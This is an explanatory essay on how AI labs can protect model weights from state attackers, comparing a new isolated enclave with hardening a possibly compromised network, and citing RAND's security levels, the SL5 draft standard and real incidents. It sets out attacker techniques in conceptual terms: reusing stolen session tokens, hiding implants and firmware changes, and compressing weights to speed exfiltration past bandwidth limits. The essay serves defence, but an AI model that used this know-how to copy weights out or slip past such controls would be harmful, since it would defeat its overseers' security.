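# Building a new isolated enclave or hardening a possibly compromised network: how AI labs can secure model weights

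## What weight security protects, and what a possible prior compromise changes

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They start as random values, and training adjusts them over weeks or months, on thousands of specialised chips, until the model does its tasks well. The trained weights hold almost all of the model's abilities, and anyone who copies them can run it. Weight security means preventing that copying. For AI labs, the companies that build the strongest models, the hardest opponent is a state attacker, meaning an intelligence service, a military unit, or a group working for one, with a large budget and the patience to keep trying for years.

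Most of that work goes into keeping attackers out. But a patient intelligence service may have got in before the lab took the threat seriously, in which case better defences against entry aren't enough. The lab can build a new, isolated environment for its most capable models, harden its existing network, or combine the two. How much the choice matters depends on what a thief would get and where it is stored.

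### What a thief gets

The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies about protecting weights. It singled weights out because they combine everything that is expensive about a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both old models now. Reproducing such a model would take chips, training data and algorithmic improvements, but someone who stole the weights would need far less. RAND estimated that running the finished model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief would also need the architecture, meaning the plan of how the weights fit together, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

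The lab also loses control over how people use the model. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry task force on the highest level of protection, noted in the talk *Security* that a thief can remove the safety training a lab adds before release. The lab cannot take the weights back either. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

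*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a US commission on relations with China, argued that until recently China had only limited reasons to steal AI. Its companies compete by giving away models that are good enough for many uses. Its government blocks American AI services at the border and probably fears foreign models with hidden triggers. Lohn says this has changed because the best models now give a real advantage in finding software vulnerabilities, and labs have started to hold some of them back. When Lohn testified in April 2026, outsiders could not try Anthropic's Mythos model, so the Chinese government would have had to steal it to find out what it could do.

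The Cipher Brief's opinion column *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* made the same point about internal models generally. A stolen model that automates AI research could help build its own successor. The thief could also distil it by training smaller, cheaper models on its outputs. Distilling a publicly sold model doesn't require a break-in, and Lohn noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet all accuse China of doing this already. So theft probably adds the most value for models that no outsider can query, which are also the ones a lab would most want to isolate.

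Attackers with access to a network can use it for sabotage as well as theft. Thiergart expects the incentive for sabotage to grow as the gap between rival countries narrows, since corrupting a training run could set the victim back months at a bad time.

### Where the weights sit

A model's weights are stored in many places. During training, the current values are spread across the memory of thousands of chips in a data centre (the training cluster), and the software regularly saves a complete copy to storage in case something fails. The finished model is copied to serving systems, the machines that answer customers' requests, which are often at several sites and sometimes in buildings that another company owns. Researchers load more copies to test the model or train it further. Thiergart said in May 2025 that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware, including laptops, though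 labs would probably scale that back.

RAND drew two practical consequences. Customers expect a commercial model to be online at all hours, which limits how far a lab can isolate it. On the other hand the files run to terabytes, and it is easier to notice someone copying terabytes than someone copying a design document. (An engineer can carry an architecture out in their head. Thiergart made a similar point about algorithmic secrets, which may come to a couple of lines of code.)

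The size of the files is a weaker protection against a patient thief. Copying a two-terabyte model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours, and a lab that watches its outgoing traffic has a good chance of seeing it. Spread over ninety days, the same copy needs about two megabits per second, roughly the traffic of one video call. The thief would need a foothold for those ninety days, meaning any way to keep access, such as a stolen password or hidden software.

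### The five security levels

RAND's study also set out a scale for weight security that much of the field has since adopted. Each level describes the attacker a lab should probably be able to stop.

| Security level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate, opportunistic effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable states' hacking units |
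| SL5 | Top-priority operations by those same units |

The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most here because leading state attackers enter the threat model at SL4. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps doing some of SL4 and others well behind. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), the reviews put both labs at or just below level three. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributed the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. One personal estimate and one leaked rating, nineteen months apart, are a poor basis for measuring progress, but both indicate that neither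 company could reliably keep out a skilled state team.

The labs know they are targets. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that they were recruiting from US intelligence agencies, with OpenAI reportedly recruiting from the CIA.

If a lab is at SL3 today and has never been higher, a competent state operation could probably have broken in at any point in the lab's history. Reaching SL4 next year would make the next break-in harder, but it would not undo one from two years ago unless the upgrade included a search for intruders. Whether the published levels assume a clean start is a separate question.

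### Forms of prior compromise

Prior compromise means that an intruder, an implant or a recruited insider is already present when the security upgrade begins. This is a problem because many familiar controls work at a boundary. A firewall filters traffic as it arrives, a login page checks a password and a code from a phone, and a background check happens before someone starts work. These controls are useful against the next attacker, but someone who is already inside has no reason to pass through them again.

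Stolen credentials are the clearest example. They include passwords, the keys that programs use to identify themselves to one another, and the session tokens that a system issues after login so that users don't have to log in again at every click. The system lets in anyone who holds a valid token. Even if the lab introduces a much stricter login, an intruder with a valid token can bypass it and keep access until the token expires or someone revokes it.

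Firewalls traditionally block uninvited connections from outside but place fewer limits on connections that start inside the network, since employees and servers make those all day. An implant hidden on an internal machine can therefore get past the firewall by opening the connection itself, then receive instructions and send data out in small amounts. It can also stay inactive for months, which leaves very little for anyone to notice.

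Firmware is software stored in a device's own chips that starts before the operating system does. A server has firmware on its main board, in its disks and network cards, and in the small separate computer that lets administrators manage the machine remotely. If an intruder alters firmware, wiping the disk and reinstalling everything doesn't remove the change. Security software is of limited help because it runs on top of the firmware and has to rely on the information the firmware provides.

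Build systems are the machines that turn source code into finished programs and sign them as genuine. An attacker who controls one can change a program after engineers have reviewed the code but before the system signs it. The altered program then has a valid signature, so it passes later signature checks.

An incident in May 2026 showed several of these in sequence. Attackers tampered with TanStack, a widely used set of free software components, without stealing a publishing password. The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm* explained that their code took over a machine in the middle of a build, and TanStack's legitimate release process then published the infected packages. The malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), it took a limited amount of credential material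 from code repositories that the two employees could open. Those repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. OpenAI isolated the machines, replaced the credentials and began to replace the certificates. It found no sign that anyone had misused the credentials or reached its intellectual property. OpenAI had already started to roll out settings that would have blocked the download, but those two devices didn't have them yet.

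The remaining risk is people. A recruited employee has a real badge, a real account and a good reason to be there, so controls at the entrance let them through. Lohn described China's use of both rewards and coercion to acquire AI expertise, citing the Thousand Talents Program for the first and Operation Fox Hunt for the second. Vetting at hiring can miss this because the offer or threat may come years later. An administrator who can grant access to others would be as useful to an attacker as a researcher who handles weights.

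A capable intruder will usually want more than one foothold, and can use each to restore the others. If the lab changes every password while an implant is still recording keystrokes, the intruder soon has the new passwords.

An intruder with a foothold elsewhere in the company, say on a laptop in the finance department, still has to find a path to the storage that holds the model and then get terabytes out. Controls close to the weights apply to both insiders and outsiders. RAND observed that most uses of a model don't require anyone to read the full set of weights, so a lab can put them behind interfaces that let people use the model but make it hard to copy.

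### What is publicly known about intrusions at AI labs

The best-known break-in at a leading lab happened at OpenAI in 2023. A hacker got into its internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed their latest technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024, and Dey and Timsina (2024) summarised the story for Reuters. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but made no public announcement, on the grounds that no customer or partner information had been stolen. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no government ties, and they did not inform federal law enforcement. Fortune (2024) reported that the breach led Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an employee, to write to the board about the company's security.

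This is thin evidence of state penetration, but how the case came to light may be more telling. OpenAI judged for itself who the hacker was, without the agencies best placed to check, and the public learned of the intrusion only through the press, more than a year later. A lack of reported intrusions at other labs is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

The other case concerns an insider, Google software engineer Linwei Ding. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time, Ding was discussing a post as chief technology officer with one Chinese company and setting up another. The pages described Google's AI chips and network cards, and the software that joins thousands of chips into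 a supercomputer. The department did not list model weights among the material.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out all the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that the conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that Ding was sentenced in September to twelve months less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s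 company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. This weakens the case as an example of Chinese state espionage. But if a disorganised amateur could copy documents for most of a year at a company with a strong reputation for security, a trained service with a recruit in the same job could presumably do at least as much. However, two thousand pages contain far less data than a frontier model, so Ding's success is weak evidence about whether anyone could have stolen the weights.

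These two cases make prior compromise plausible, but neither shows a lasting foothold near model weights or state involvement. They fall well short of supporting some people's claim that foreign states have already penetrated every leading US lab.

### The choice a lab faces

Suppose a lab has grown quickly for five years. It has several thousand employees and contractors, a network that nobody designed as a whole, and models that a state may already have copied. In six months it plans to start training a model that it expects to do much of its AI research, and that would be worth more to a foreign government than everything the lab has now. The lab can't undo any theft that has already happened, but it still has a few months to decide where to create the new weights.

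A lab could build an enclave, a separate computing environment with its own hardware, accounts and boundary, cut off from the ordinary network. The strictest version is air-gapped, meaning it has no network connection to outside systems. A small group of vetted staff would train the model there. An intruder in the old network would then have no direct route to the model, but most of the training code, data and staff would still come from the old organisation.

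The lab could instead harden the network, raising its security while people keep working in it. It would search for intruders, replace credentials, reduce the number of people and programs that can read weights, and watch outgoing traffic more closely. Training could start on time, but if the search missed an intruder, the lab would be training the new model within that intruder's reach.

Or the lab could start hardening its existing network immediately, build the enclave at the same time, and move its most valuable weights there when the enclave is ready. If that takes longer than six months, the lab has to decide whether to delay the training run.

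## The case for building a new isolated enclave

Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, published a forceful version of this case in April 2025. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) says that all the leading US labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party already has access. It says other powers probably have access too. It concludes that a secure project to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at all tasks) needs a new data centre, with security designed in from the start. The report considers a possible national project, but most of the reasoning also applies to a lab acting alone.

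One argument for building a new enclave is that intruders are already inside the existing networks. The other is that existing buildings and chips can't meet the required standard, even if no one has compromised them. Either argument could be right without the other, and they support building rather different things.

### The evidence for penetration

Harris and Harris interviewed more than a hundred people over a year-long investigation, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former operators of state hacking campaigns. The claim about penetration seems to rest on a much smaller part of that work. Its closest thing to a source is a former defence official with extensive counterintelligence experience, who told them that the labs were almost certainly severely penetrated. They don't say whether the official had seen evidence from any lab's network or was inferring this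 from how Chinese intelligence usually behaves.

In an earlier investigation, which ended in 2024, lab insiders also told the same team that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. A former senior intelligence official described non-public cases in which China had acquired unpublished Google research and made it widely available to university students. A former OpenAI researcher told the team about two vulnerabilities at the company. One could give users access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights out unnoticed. The researcher said managers and security staff had known about both for months without fixing them.

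Perrigo reported in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that the pair had also learned that attackers had stolen intellectual property from a top US technology company's AI data centre. OpenAI told Perrigo that the claims about its security appeared outdated.

A vulnerability shows only that a thief could have got in. Harris and Harris argue that if news of the two flaws reached them, Chinese intelligence had probably heard as well, which is reasonable but only a guess. Readers of the public version can't check much of the rest, because Harris and Harris blacked out many passages, often on methods of attack and defence. They also randomised the length of the blacked-out text, so readers can't tell whether a gap covers three words or a page of evidence. They say the full version circulated inside the White House, so some officials may know more.

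The public record contains much less evidence of theft than the insiders describe. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The insiders could still be right, since OpenAI's 2023 breach stayed out of public view for more than a year. But other confident statements of the claim are no better sourced. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who said he assumes that China downloads all the American labs' research and code every night.

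"Penetrated" can mean that a researcher passes unpublished papers to a foreign university or, far more seriously, that an intelligence service controls the accounts of the people who administer the weight storage. Most of the testimony about actual losses concerns research, and a separate network for weights would do little to stop a researcher from disclosing it. RAND noted in a later report on algorithmic insights that a lab can centralise and secure its weights, whereas insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads.

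Forensic evidence would best support the strong claim. The claim would be nearly settled if investigators with full access found state implants at several labs, or if the US government published evidence of them. A Chinese model whose weights clearly derived from an unreleased American model would be almost as strong evidence.

Thorough searches that found nothing would count only somewhat against the claim, because intelligence services are good at hiding. The behaviour of Chinese companies may be more informative. Harris and Harris think people should assume that the Chinese government knows all the labs' algorithmic secrets and has passed them to its leading AI companies. If those companies also had the weights, it would be odd for them to distil American models through public interfaces, as American labs accuse them of doing. However, an intelligence service might keep stolen weights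 to itself to protect its source.

At least one state has probably had some access to at least one lab, given how weak lab security has been and what state hackers can do. The public evidence doesn't establish the much stronger claim that every leading lab today has a hostile intruder close enough to the weights to matter.

### Why start again instead of searching

A lab can only remove the attacker footholds it has found, and a search doesn't show how many remain. The argument for an enclave therefore doesn't require anything close to certainty that the existing network is compromised.

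A search that finds nothing should reassure a lab less if the lab already thought an intruder was likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a search has a two-in-three chance of detecting an intruder who is present. A lab that starts with a 30% estimate of an intruder should lower it to 12.5% after a clean search. If it starts at 95%, which is roughly what "almost certainly" means, it should lower the estimate only to 86%. Anyone who accepts Gladstone's claim should therefore take very little comfort from a clean search. Even a lab that ends up at 12.5% might hesitate to train its most valuable model on that network.

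Building a new environment avoids the need for a complete list of what has been compromised in the old one. The lab starts with nothing and decides what to let in. The accounts are new, so passwords stolen from the old network don't work. An implant on an old laptop has no connection to the new machines. An intruder who spent three years in the old network has to attack again from outside, against the lab's current defences. This works only as far as the lab controls what it carries across. It will have to carry across a great deal, but it can at least count what it moves.

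A system built for one purpose is also easier to check. On an ordinary company network, people install new tools every week and connect from hotels, so investigators spend much of their time on unusual activity that turns out to be harmless. If a network runs only a short list of approved programs, the presence of an unknown one is reason enough to investigate. Harris and Harris suggest starting very small, with a single AI chip or a pod of eight on a simulated network. Hired attackers would try to break in, and the lab would fix what they found before building anything larger. Aschenbrenner likewise expected security at this level to take several rounds of trial and correction, which is a reason to start early. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, applies the idea to hardware and proposes dedicated devices that would enforce the protection of weights and give an attacker far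 fewer ways in.

A new enclave would have fewer kinds of software and fewer people than the existing network, but not less equipment. A cluster that can train a leading model has many thousands of chips, and each server has its own firmware. The machines are nearly identical, which helps because a lab can compare them and look for the one that differs.

The last step in the argument is about physics and manufacturing. Computers give off faint radio signals, sounds and vibrations, and their power use varies with the work they do. An attacker who measures these from outside can sometimes work out what the machine is processing. This is called a side-channel attack, and the US government uses the name TEMPEST for the electromagnetic kind and the defences against it. Many specialists think such signals carry too little information to leak a whole set of weights, but they might leak the key that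 decrypts the weights. Harris and Harris think it plausible that some states can extract weights directly under certain conditions, though most of their reasons are redacted. The only evidence they could share was a live demonstration in which an attack used the hardware's power use to reconstruct the architecture of a small AI model, which falls far short of copying terabytes of weights.

The known defences, which include metal shielding, controlled zones around sensitive areas, and minimum distances between ventilation ducts and sensitive equipment, affect the shape of the building. Harris and Harris add that servers need to stand apart from the inner and outer walls, which changes the footprint of the whole campus. They knew of several teams studying whether an existing data centre could reach this level, and the teams had tentatively concluded that it couldn't. An AI security expert who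 often works with the labs told them that going from SL4 to SL5 would almost certainly require new facilities, and several specialists in physical and personnel security agreed. Edouard Harris told Perrigo that the industry might end up with dozens of "stranded assets", expensive sites that nobody can upgrade far enough.

Nobody has published the teams' work, so outsiders can't tell which requirement they failed to meet. Harris and Harris also concede that if the country recognises the need late, it will have "no choice but to urgently retrofit key facilities". The two positions are compatible if retrofitting raises security without reaching the top level. Still, even the strongest advocates of a new build expect people to harden existing facilities when time runs short.

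Advocates of a new enclave don't think it would be impenetrable. Harris and Harris say a perfect fortress isn't possible, and they want counterintelligence teams working against the attackers from the first day. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists digital access to air-gapped networks among the routes a defender has to consider, and Aschenbrenner points out that attackers have got into an air-gapped nuclear weapons programme. An air gap makes an attack slower and more expensive, and often forces the attacker to use a person or a physical device.

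### The design in the draft standard

The most detailed public plan for such an enclave comes from the SL5 Task Force, an industry group that Thiergart co-leads. Version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* came out in March (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It covers only the measures that a lab has to plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips, and leaves the rest for later versions. The web edition, updated on 4 June (SL5 Task Force, 2026), is still version 0.1 and has 43 controls and the same architecture as in March.

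Proponents of a new enclave have in mind an attacker with about a thousand skilled people working for years, up to a billion dollars, and a state's infrastructure. They expect the main user to be a lab close to automating its own AI research. Such a lab would get more value from running its best model internally than from selling access to it. The model therefore wouldn't have to serve customers over the internet, which removes much of the commercial objection to isolation.

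The design has two layers. The outer one, the SL5 Network, is air-gapped. Researchers write code there, and the lab develops and uses its models there. Inside it are smaller zones called Weight Enclaves, which hold the machines that can read the protected weights. (The whole SL5 Network is an enclave in the ordinary sense too, but the task force keeps the word for the inner zones.)

Suppose a researcher wants to change how the lab trains its main model. The researcher goes to a terminal in a secured room, which could be in San Francisco, hundreds of miles from the data centre, and writes the change on the outer network. On that network, people can try out code that nobody has fully reviewed, and AI models can run their own research experiments in confined machines with few privileges. Before the change can run next to the weights, it has to pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature.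 The chips in the Weight Enclave check the signature and won't run anything without one.

Thiergart and colleagues also ban interactive coding inside Weight Enclaves. Researchers are used to typing a command, looking at the result and typing another, which is often how they find out why a training run has gone wrong. An intruder with a stolen account would want to work the same way. Under the ban, the lab must test and sign every step before it runs. This is probably the rule researchers would notice most, and how much it slows them depends on how quickly the lab can test and sign.

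Results leave the Weight Enclave over a link with a hardware speed limit, which the lab sets low enough that copying the weights out would take impractically long. The limit is especially useful against an intruder the lab has failed to detect, because it works even if nobody notices the theft. It does depend on the weights being much larger than the outputs the lab needs, and Thiergart and colleagues say a lab must find another control if that changes. To stay within the limit, a lab can reduce the size of results before they leave, for example by removing the model's long intermediate reasoning.

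Each Weight Enclave has to fit in one physical facility. A lab can have several enclaves but can't connect them directly by network, so staff have to carry any transfer that exceeds the speed limit on encrypted disks. Ordinary parts of the SL5 Network can span several sites. On each link between sites, the lab installs two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

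The one-building rule is a serious constraint on labs that train a model across several data centres, because the sites must constantly exchange huge amounts of data and carrying disks between them is no substitute. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be infeasible under the rule, and they ask for evidence on whether long-distance links could be secure enough to relax it. Former cyber operators told Harris and Harris that even private fibre lines between sites are highly vulnerable to established state methods. If they are right, a lab that needs more computing power than one site can hold will have to either train a smaller model or abandon the rule.

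The buildings follow the rules that US intelligence agencies use for SCIFs, the sealed rooms where people handle the most sensitive classified material. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier with soundproofing and usually no windows. People enter through a small lobby with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind someone else. Wireless devices are forbidden, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Shielding around the perimeter blocks radio signals. The racks that process the protected models have their own shielding, rated at 100 decibels, which cuts the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion.

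The AI chips also need to change. In an ordinary server, the main processor can read much of what the AI chip is doing, so an attacker who controls the server can get the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that block outside access to their memory, prove their identity and check their own code, all without trusting the server. Manufacturers have to include these features before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. When the draft came out in March, the available chips didn't meet the requirement. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, still relied on the server's processor for some of these functions, and commercial designs generally don't defend against physical attacks. A lab that followed the rest of the draft might therefore still have to wait for suitable chips.

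The design would restrict most staff less than the comparison with a military base suggests. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's weight-security study, told AI Frontiers (*Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, 2025) that SL5's rules would affect only the small groups working directly on the best models, and that a lab wouldn't have to put its whole organisation in a SCIF. The draft falls somewhere between Nevo's description and Aschenbrenner's proposal to put all research staff in SCIFs. Most researchers could stay out of the Weight Enclaves, but anyone who uses the SL5 Network has to do so from a secured room. A lab that protects its research code and algorithmic secrets as well as its weights will therefore need many desks in secured rooms.

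Most of this is still at the planning stage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says the aim is to let labs switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, which is possible only if the buildings and chips already exist. Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs, according to MATS, a research training programme. The draft lists senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic among its contributors but notes that being listed doesn't imply endorsement.

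### What needs a new building and what doesn't

Much of this design has nothing to do with construction. Sorted by what a lab would have to buy or build, it looks roughly like this:

| Part of the design | What the lab needs |
|---|---|
| Radio shielding of whole halls, filtered power, servers set back from the walls | New construction, or a very extensive rebuild |
| AI chips that protect weights from their own server | New chip designs, agreed with the manufacturer before tapeout |
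| Secured rooms for staff | Building work, possibly inside existing offices |
| A network with no outside connections | New servers, switches and cables |
| Clean accounts, keys and administrators' computers | New machines and a fresh set of credentials |
| Signed code only, no interactive coding | New software and different working habits |
| A limit on outgoing data | A hardware device at the boundary |

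The case for new construction is stronger for data halls than for staff rooms. Government agencies often put SCIFs inside ordinary office buildings, but a data hall is harder to seal because power lines and cooling pipes pass through its walls. Even for data halls, Thiergart and colleagues make a weaker claim than Harris and Harris. They say that labs can't retrofit these capabilities on short notice, but they don't rule out retrofitting altogether, and they ask for TEMPEST protection in the construction "to the maximum extent practicable". They also haven't decided whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, its own room or its own building. A lab that could meet the requirement with separate racks in an existing hall would pay much less than one that had to build on an empty site.

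The arguments about shielding and chips apply even to a lab that has never had an intruder. Someone can measure radio signals from across the road without access to the network, and a chip without memory protection is equally weak in an uncompromised data centre. So the difficulty of retrofitting a data centre isn't evidence that anyone has already broken in, although Harris and Harris present the two claims side by side and a reader could easily take each as support for the other.

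To address the worry about existing intruders, a lab needs new machines, new accounts and a boundary where everything that crosses is checked. It could set these up in a closed-off part of a data centre it already uses, without a new building. The lab with six months before its big training run couldn't build a new data centre in that time, but it might manage this smaller version. It would still be exposed to side-channel attacks, but those probably take much more effort than logging in with a password stolen two years ago, which the new machines and accounts would prevent.

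## The case for hardening the network the lab already has

An enclave protects only what the lab puts in it, and the lab's current models stay on the ordinary network while the enclave is being built. Some of them, such as those withheld from the public, are already worth stealing, and a foreign intelligence service that wants one has no reason to wait for its successor. A lab that moves its best security engineers to an enclave for future models and neglects its existing network could have a current model stolen before the enclave is finished.

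The wait could be long. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) cited RAND's view that the research needed for the highest level of protection might take five years. Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic, guessed that reaching that level would cost about a third of an AI company's budget, but was not very confident in either figure, and both date from February 2024 or earlier. The SL5 Task Force hopes for a much faster switch, but only at labs that already have the buildings and chips.

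Researchers also need to work with the models constantly. If an enclave's ban on interactive coding makes that work very slow, the lab does less research, or people find reasons to keep a copy outside the enclave, where it is easier to use.

Hardening can include controls between an intruder and the weights, as well as stronger defenses against entry. Several of these controls work even if the lab never detects the intruder. Without them, these arguments would be weak, because stronger defenses against entry don't stop an intruder who got in two years ago.

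### Planning for an intruder who stays

Security engineers call this approach "assume breach", which means designing a network as if an attacker were already using it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives detailed guidance on it in *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (SP 800-160, volume 2; Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021). The guidance assumes that a capable attacker will get in, stay for a long time and adapt to the defenders' actions. Ross and colleagues doubt that an organisation can be certain it has removed such an attacker, who may in any case come back. Sometimes, they write, the best available outcome is to contain the attacker's code, or to slow its spread until the organisation has done its essential work.

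Perimeter security rests on the more hopeful assumption that defenders can keep attackers out, or can quickly find and remove them, according to MITRE's *Supply Chain Attacks and Resiliency Mitigations* (2018), a presentation by a non-profit that does research for the US government. Under this approach, a computer inside the firewall can reach most internal services simply because it is inside. Ward (2014) pointed out in *BeyondCorp* that an attacker who gets through the firewall has fairly easy access to the privileged network behind it.

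Someone who assumes a breach worries more about what an intruder on one laptop can reach next. NIST describes the aims as hindering an attacker's movement between machines, making each step more work, and reducing the time the attacker has.

Many of the techniques don't require the defenders to detect an intrusion. An organisation can rebuild its machines from a trusted copy every few days, which removes any implant from the disk, though altered firmware would survive. It can divide the network into zones in advance, so that a foothold in one doesn't give access to the next, or use products from different manufacturers, so that one flaw doesn't expose every system. Ross and colleagues intend the guidance for existing systems as well as new ones, including systems that stay in daily use during the upgrade.

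The doctrine doesn't fit weight theft perfectly, though. Ross and colleagues mainly want to keep an organisation's essential work going, which they contrast with a focus on protecting information. A power company that keeps the electricity on with an intruder in its network has succeeded by that standard. An AI lab could finish every training run on schedule and still fail, because the intruder needs to copy the weights only once. The lab therefore has to treat the secrecy of the weights as part of its essential work. Slowing the thief helps only if the lab uses the extra time to notice the theft, or if the copying would take so long that the model would be obsolete before it finished.

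### What the measures block and what they leave

Suppose an intruder has four footholds in a lab: a stolen session token, an implant on a researcher's laptop, altered firmware in a server that handles weights, and a recruited employee. No single measure deals with all four.

The cheapest measure is to keep fewer copies of the weights. Once the lab deletes the weights from laptops, test machines and forgotten backups, a foothold on any of those machines is much less useful to an attacker, even if nobody finds it. Checkpoints, the copies that a training run saves as it goes, are harder to do without. The Foundation for American Innovation warned in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) that existing security standards don't cover access to checkpoints well enough. Retired hardware needs attention too, and RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* include tracking and destroying it. Deleting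 copies doesn't protect against the firmware implant, which is already next to a copy the lab needs.

Hardware-backed logins require a small physical key, either instead of a password or alongside it. The key holds a secret that never leaves it, and it won't respond to a fake login page. A stolen password is then useless on its own. The stolen session token still works, though, and the implant on the laptop can wait for the researcher to log in and then use the open session. A lab that introduces these keys also has to cancel every existing session and check that the intruder hasn't registered a key of their own. Programs that log in to other programs need separate treatment, because nobody is there to touch a key.

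Administrators deserve special protection because they control everyone else's access. On many networks they read email and manage servers from the same computer, so one malicious attachment can give an attacker control of the whole network. For managing servers, the lab can give them a second computer that runs only a few approved programs and can't browse the web. This stops an attacker from using a compromised ordinary laptop to gain an administrator's powers, but it doesn't stop an administrator whom the attacker has recruited.

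It also leaves the small computers inside servers that allow remote management. The Foundation for American Innovation said that one compromise of these controllers, or of the software that coordinates the cluster, can spread to many machines. It recommended isolating the controllers' network and giving it the highest level of protection. Locking down a laptop helps only to a limited extent if an intruder can reach the same controls another way.

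Requiring two people to approve access to the weights is the first of these measures to have much effect against an employee working for an attacker. In Anthropic's version, described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs the weights has to use a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's permission, which expires automatically. An implant on one researcher's laptop can no longer get the weights by using that researcher's account alone. Two such employees could still approve each other's requests, and an approver who sees forty requests a day may stop reading them. The rule also doesn't cover the programs that serve customers, which read the weights all day without approval. An intruder who controls a server running these programs could do the same.

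Code signing is meant to keep out unfamiliar software by letting machines run only code with a valid signature. The lab can apply a similar rule to staff laptops by allowing only approved programs, so an ordinary implant fails to start. But an attacker who controls a build, as in the TanStack incident, can get past the check, and altered firmware runs before the check does. Anthropic claimed only that its laptop controls block "less sophisticated malware". In its most sensitive code repositories, Anthropic also requires signatures and, for some changes, additional reviews.

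Anthropic installed more than a hundred new controls, including these, while it continued to train and sell models, with 5.2% of its staff in security and related jobs. This is decent evidence that a lab can harden a network in use, but not that the hardened network would stop an intelligence service, because Anthropic explicitly excluded targeted state attacks and sophisticated or state-recruited insiders from the threats the programme had to withstand.

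### Limiting how fast data can leave

An outbound bandwidth limit slows theft because the weights are so large. Suppose the model occupies 2 terabytes and all connections out of the cluster together carry at most 10 megabits per second. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, so copying the weights out would take 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days, whatever credentials the thief has stolen.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, written by Ryan Greenblatt in 2024, took the idea further. If a lab can cap the total data that ever leaves at less than the size of the model, an attacker can't get the full weights out over the network, even with complete control of the servers. Greenblatt gave this about a 25% chance of working cheaply enough to force attackers into physical theft, and about a 60% chance that serious effort on upload limits would at least add a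 useful line of defence. Greenblatt disclaimed expertise in security, so these are best read as one outsider's estimates.

A limit on speed alone only delays a theft, so the lab has to detect it before the copy is finished. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, modelled this with a fixed chance of detection each day. If the daily chance is *p* and the copy takes *T* days, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>. With a 5% daily chance, chosen here for illustration, a thief who needs 18.5 days succeeds about 39% of the time. If nobody watches the traffic, *p* is close to zero and the thief can succeed even if the copy takes a long time.

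Attackers could steal the weights much faster by compressing them first. Brown and colleagues found that weights could be shrunk by 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality, which would cut the 18.5 days to about 1.2 days at the low end and 4.4 hours at the high end. With the same 5% daily chance of detection, a thief who needs 1.2 days gets away about 94% of the time. They tested how well models recovered from compression only on small open models, with up to 7 billion parameters (individual weights), so the same ratios may not hold for a frontier model. However, their measurements suggested that larger models are easier to compress.

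The lab could lower the limit, but to make even a hundredfold-compressed copy take a year, it would have to allow only about 5 kilobits per second, or roughly a hundred words of plain text each second. That could be enough for a few researchers who read summaries of their results, but not for a company that serves millions of customers.

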